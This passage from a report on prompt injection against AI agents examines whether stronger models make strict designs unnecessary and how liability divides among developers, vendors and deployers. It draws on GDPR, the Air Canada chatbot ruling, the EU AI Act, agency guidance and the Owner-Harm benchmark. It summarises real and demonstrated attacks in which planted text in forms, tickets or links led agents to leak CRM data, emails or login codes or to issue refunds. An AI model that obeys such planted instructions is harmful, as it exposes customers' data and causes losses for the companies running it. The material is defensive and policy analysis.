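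### Will stronger models make strict designs unnecessary?

There is a serious case for waiting for better models. Leading models have become much harder to manipulate, and fixed attacks that worked in 2024 mostly fail against them. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks people devised in a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. In their own tests, three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon 150 times per scenario and never succeeded. If this continues, a company that builds a strict agent today will have accepted slower service and paid for extra staff to prevent attacks that would have failed against the next model anyway. Human employees can be fooled too, and companies manage that risk with training, limits and insurance.

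The main reply is that attackers get the stronger models too. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the success rate against the same model within 150 attempts rose from zero to 13%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. The comparison with employees also favours limiting what an agent can do, since a shop restricts how much even a well-trained new clerk can refund and to which cards.

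Someone who favours waiting could reply that few criminals will run 16 agents against a shop, and that the shop would notice 320 strange messages. This argument is reasonable when an attacker must practise on the live agent and gains little from each success, but weaker when the attacker can practise on a private copy or when one success yields a customer database.

Stronger models may also lose less performance under strict designs. Under CaMeL, GPT-5.4 mini completed 53% of its tasks in AutoDojo, twice the rate of the older GPT-4o mini. The trend is uneven, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the most tasks of any model without a defence but only 39% under CaMeL. Still, a deployer that adopts strict limits now may be able to relax some later, which would probably be easier than adding limits after a theft.

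Better resistance to planted instructions would also do nothing to stop plain lies like those of the Instagram thieves.

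## Who is responsible when an agent is manipulated?

The attacker is to blame, but victims often cannot identify the attacker, let alone recover their money. Responsibility then falls on the companies that built and deployed the agent. Under current law, most of it falls on the deployer, even where another company made the mistake.

### Four parties

| Party | What it can control | What it cannot control |
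|---|---|---|
| Model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | How the model learns to treat planted text, who may use the model, which test results to publish | The tools and records that others connect to the model |
| Platform vendor, such as Salesforce with Agentforce | How outside text reaches the model, the default settings, the checks on offer | Which data customers load, and which settings they change |
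| Deployer, such as the retailer in the kettle example | The agent's permissions, who must approve its actions, what it records | The model's training and the vendor's code |
| Attacker | The text, its timing and the number of attempts | The agent's permissions |

One company can have several of these roles. Meta both built and deployed its support assistant, so it had no outside platform vendor to share the blame for the Instagram thefts. Most deployers buy their agents, and the contract largely determines what they can recover from the vendor after a loss.

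### Duties when personal data leaks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that deploys an agent is normally the controller of its customers' records, because it decides why and how to use their personal data. Its platform vendor is normally a processor, because it handles the data on the organisation's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost.

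A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. Authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

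A breach includes any security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure, access or alteration, so it makes no legal difference whether a thief used a stolen password or text planted in a lead form. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely because a criminal caused the damage. The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. A company that let its agent read the whole CRM to summarise one lead might struggle to prove this.

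The 72-hour notification deadline starts only when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The employee in the PipeLeak demonstration noticed nothing, so a real victim might have its sales leads stolen and notify nobody for months. Poor records can delay the notification, but poor record-keeping may itself violate the duty of security.

All 50 US states have breach notification laws. Meta reported the Instagram thefts to officials in Maine and Nebraska under those states' laws. Such laws typically apply when someone obtains a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to use a bank account. Many also cover login details. Some set a fixed deadline for notification, such as 30 days in California.

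US breach notification laws are narrower than the GDPR. The names, addresses and phone numbers that researchers extracted with ShareLeak are personal data under the GDPR, but losing them would not require notification in most US states. Neither the GDPR nor the US laws would normally require a company to report a fraudulent refund or a wrongly closed alert unless personal data was also compromised.

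### A chatbot's wrong answer

A deployer may also have to compensate customers for what its software tells them. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay the difference.

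Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website". It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

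The chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer to an honest question, and nobody had attacked it. The tribunal's reasoning would not help someone who tricks an agent into promising a refund, because that person cannot claim to have reasonably relied on the promise.

The Moffatt ruling might help a customer misled by text that someone else planted. Suppose a shopper buys a coat because a support agent has confirmed the false discount code that De Ceukelaire planted in a forum comment. The shopper is in much the same position as Moffatt, and the argument would depend on whether the shop took reasonable care over what its agent reads. This extrapolates from a single case, and Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court.

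### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of systems built on them, and deployers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how well these duties fit agents, and distinguish criminals who run their own agents from those who hijack somebody else's. They argue that model providers have "far greater leverage" over misuse than deployers, because they decide when to release new capabilities, who gets access and what security to build in.

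The Act's most demanding rules on misuse also apply to model providers. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those with significant effects across the EU, and must protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks these companies should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A support agent leaking one company's sales leads is a far smaller problem than any of these.

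Article 15 is more relevant to hijacking because it requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the attacks it lists, such as poisoned training data, suit conventional AI better than agents, which an attacker can lead through a series of individually harmless steps. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs, but they have no duty to anticipate new ways of hijacking it.

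Most agents in customer service and security operations centres (SOCs) probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. That category covers safety components of regulated products and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and justice. General customer service is not on the list, and under the Act's recitals a component used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. Draft guidelines from May 2026 could bring some general-purpose agents into the category, because a disclaimer would not exempt an agent if its provider's own materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

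European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the last two dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October. Because of the postponement, even the provider of a high-risk agent has no duty under Article 15 to protect it against hijacking until December 2027.

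Gardhouse and colleagues' argument about leverage is convincing for criminals who run their own agents, since a developer can refuse them access to its model. It is weaker for hijacking, because the attacker only needs a form that the agent will read, not an account with the developer. Better training makes the model less likely to comply with the attacker, but the deployer can prevent the agent from issuing fraudulent refunds altogether by removing its refund tool. In a passage on performance, Gardhouse and colleagues describe the deployer as having "perhaps the greatest ability to control AI agents in deployment", and call the light demands on it concerning.

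They also describe a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are spread across so many companies that none sees the whole risk. A deployer may not know how a model behaves under attack, while the model's developer cannot foresee which tools the deployer will connect. The Act does little to solve this problem. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses are neither model nor system providers, so their duties depend mainly on contracts. Individuals also cannot sue under the Act, so someone harmed by a hijacked agent must rely on other laws, such as the GDPR.

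### Official guidance

Government agencies have published detailed advice on agents, but none of it is legally binding. The most extensive is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

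The guidance assigns tasks to three of the four parties. Developers should give each agent its own identity and build in points where people can intervene. Developers and vendors should test agents against attacks. Vendors and operators (the guidance's term for deployers) should extend an agent's access gradually, monitor everything it does and prevent it from altering its own logs.

In one of its plausible scenarios, the deployer of a customer support agent adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker compromises it. Because the agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up, the attacker can use the agent's account tools and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The component's maker, the deployer and whoever designed the permission check all contributed to the loss.

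The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but do not say who that should be. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already do not follow this advice. Most support agents in Salesforce's survey could reach at least some sensitive data, and some SOCs let AI contain attacks without approval.

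In December 2025, the UK's NCSC similarly advised that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after precautions. The NCSC aligned its recommended precautions with a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

American standards for agents are still at an early stage. In January 2026, CAISI (2026), NIST's AI centre, asked the public how to secure agents and named hijacking as one of the risks. CIO Dive reports that the centre develops voluntary standards with industry. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

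Voluntary guidance can still affect legal cases. A European regulator deciding whether a company's security was appropriate must consider the state of the art, and published advice from national agencies is good evidence of it. After these warnings, a deployer would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

### Defect or configuration error?

When researchers report that they have hijacked an agent, the vendor has to decide whether its product is defective or the customer set it up badly. If the vendor decides the product is defective, it normally fixes it, may pay the researchers and may publish an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. If it blames the customer's setup, it may do none of these things, and each customer has to find and correct the problem.

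TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations* reports that a researcher named Russell told Microsoft about several ways to manipulate Copilot. Microsoft replied that these did not cross a security boundary and so were not vulnerabilities, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and nobody gained access to data or privileges they didn't already have. Russell considers it a security problem whenever users can push an AI beyond its intended limits.

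Microsoft did treat SearchLeak as a vulnerability. In this 2026 demonstration, the security company Varonis showed that one click on a trustworthy-looking link could expose a user's emails, files and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* reports that Microsoft issued a patch. The two decisions are consistent because only SearchLeak gave an outsider another person's data.

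That test suits a personal assistant, but it would miss some attacks on support agents. For example, a customer can make the shop lose money by talking an agent into an undeserved refund, without leaving their own session or seeing anyone else's data.

Salesforce, ServiceNow and Anthropic have answered some reports by pointing to the customer's configuration or saying that the product worked as intended. Their best argument is that nobody can yet eliminate prompt injection. If every successful injection counted as a defect, every agent on the market would be defective, and the label would not help customers choose between them. Also, only the deployer knows whether an agent that emails strangers is doing its job or leaking data.

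The researchers' best argument is that a deployer can't reasonably be blamed for leaving a default setting alone if the vendor chose it and never explained the danger. Salesforce supported this argument when it responded to PipeLeak by soon making human confirmation the default for email. The vendor could therefore reduce the risk for all its customers at once, although each customer could also have changed the setting.

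It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the attack with what they knew at the time. The answers differ from case to case:

| Case | Who could have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable's travel agent | Deployer | Stop the booking tool from changing prices |
| ServiceNow's shared password | Vendor | Give each customer a different password |
| ForcedLeak's lapsed domain | Vendor | Renew the domain or remove it from the trusted list |
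| ServiceNow's planted ticket | Both | Safer defaults, or stricter settings |
| PipeLeak | Both | Confirmation by default, or switched on by the customer |

For the last two, the vendor bears more of the responsibility if it knew about the danger and its customers did not.

The classification also affects what researchers look for. Microsoft offers Copilot bounties for significant vulnerabilities with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers", and it paid Zenity for hijacking a Copilot Studio agent. A risky default that a vendor regards as intended may earn nothing, so researchers who depend on bounties have less reason to look for such defaults. Security companies still do, partly because the publicity helps sell their products.

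Vulnerability records have a similar bias, because the catalogue works best for a flaw in a particular product that its vendor can patch. A dangerous combination of settings does not fit that model well. A company that checked only the catalogue could have missed both PipeLeak, which had no entry when Capsule published it, and ShareLeak, whose entry did not mention prompt injection. A single entry for each dangerous default, with the safer setting, would be more useful than one for every new attack wording, which would add many entries without helping anyone fix the underlying weakness.

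### Do safety tests overlook the deployer?

A deployer that will bear the loss needs to know how likely it is. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests concentrate on agents that help criminals harm third parties, and neglect agents that harm the organisation running them. They define owner-harm as any agent action that leaves this organisation worse off, and divide it into eight categories:

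- leaked credentials
- exposed infrastructure
- exposed private data
- leaked commercial confidences, such as client lists
- destroyed data or other assets
- data smuggled out through permitted tools
- hijacking
- action without the required approval

One safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in the AgentHarm test, which covers crimes such as hacking and harassment. It caught only four of the 27 injection tasks (14.8%) in the AgentDojo test, which include sending the user's money to an attacker.

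The contrast exaggerates how hard owner-harm is to detect. When Zhang and Jiang gave both tests to a general-purpose language model, it caught 62.7% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59.3% of the AgentDojo tasks. They conclude that their own system showed a large gap mainly because its handwritten rules did not fit AgentDojo's tools. With only 27 tasks, the true rate behind the 14.8% could also be anywhere from about 6% to 33%.

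They also cite three "real-world incidents", but two of these, involving Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, were researchers' demonstrations. They write that Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline to refund terms "in a legally binding interaction", but the tribunal awarded damages for a careless statement and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract.

The complaint about neglect is still largely fair. None of the four frameworks Zhang and Jiang compared covers leaks of confidential business information. Chen and colleagues' simulated support desk measures losses to the shop, but few other tests do.

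Developers also cannot prevent manipulation alone, because an action that is harmless for one company can harm another. Forwarding a price list to an outside address is routine if the address belongs to a partner, but it is a leak if the address belongs to a competitor. A general filter cannot distinguish these cases unless the deployer specifies whom it trusts, what it owns and which actions it has authorised.

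Owner-harm also leaves out much of the harm to customers. Zhang and Jiang's definition counts the Instagram thefts only as far as they hurt Meta, not the account owners. A deployer that tests only for its own losses could therefore miss harm it is answerable for under the GDPR.
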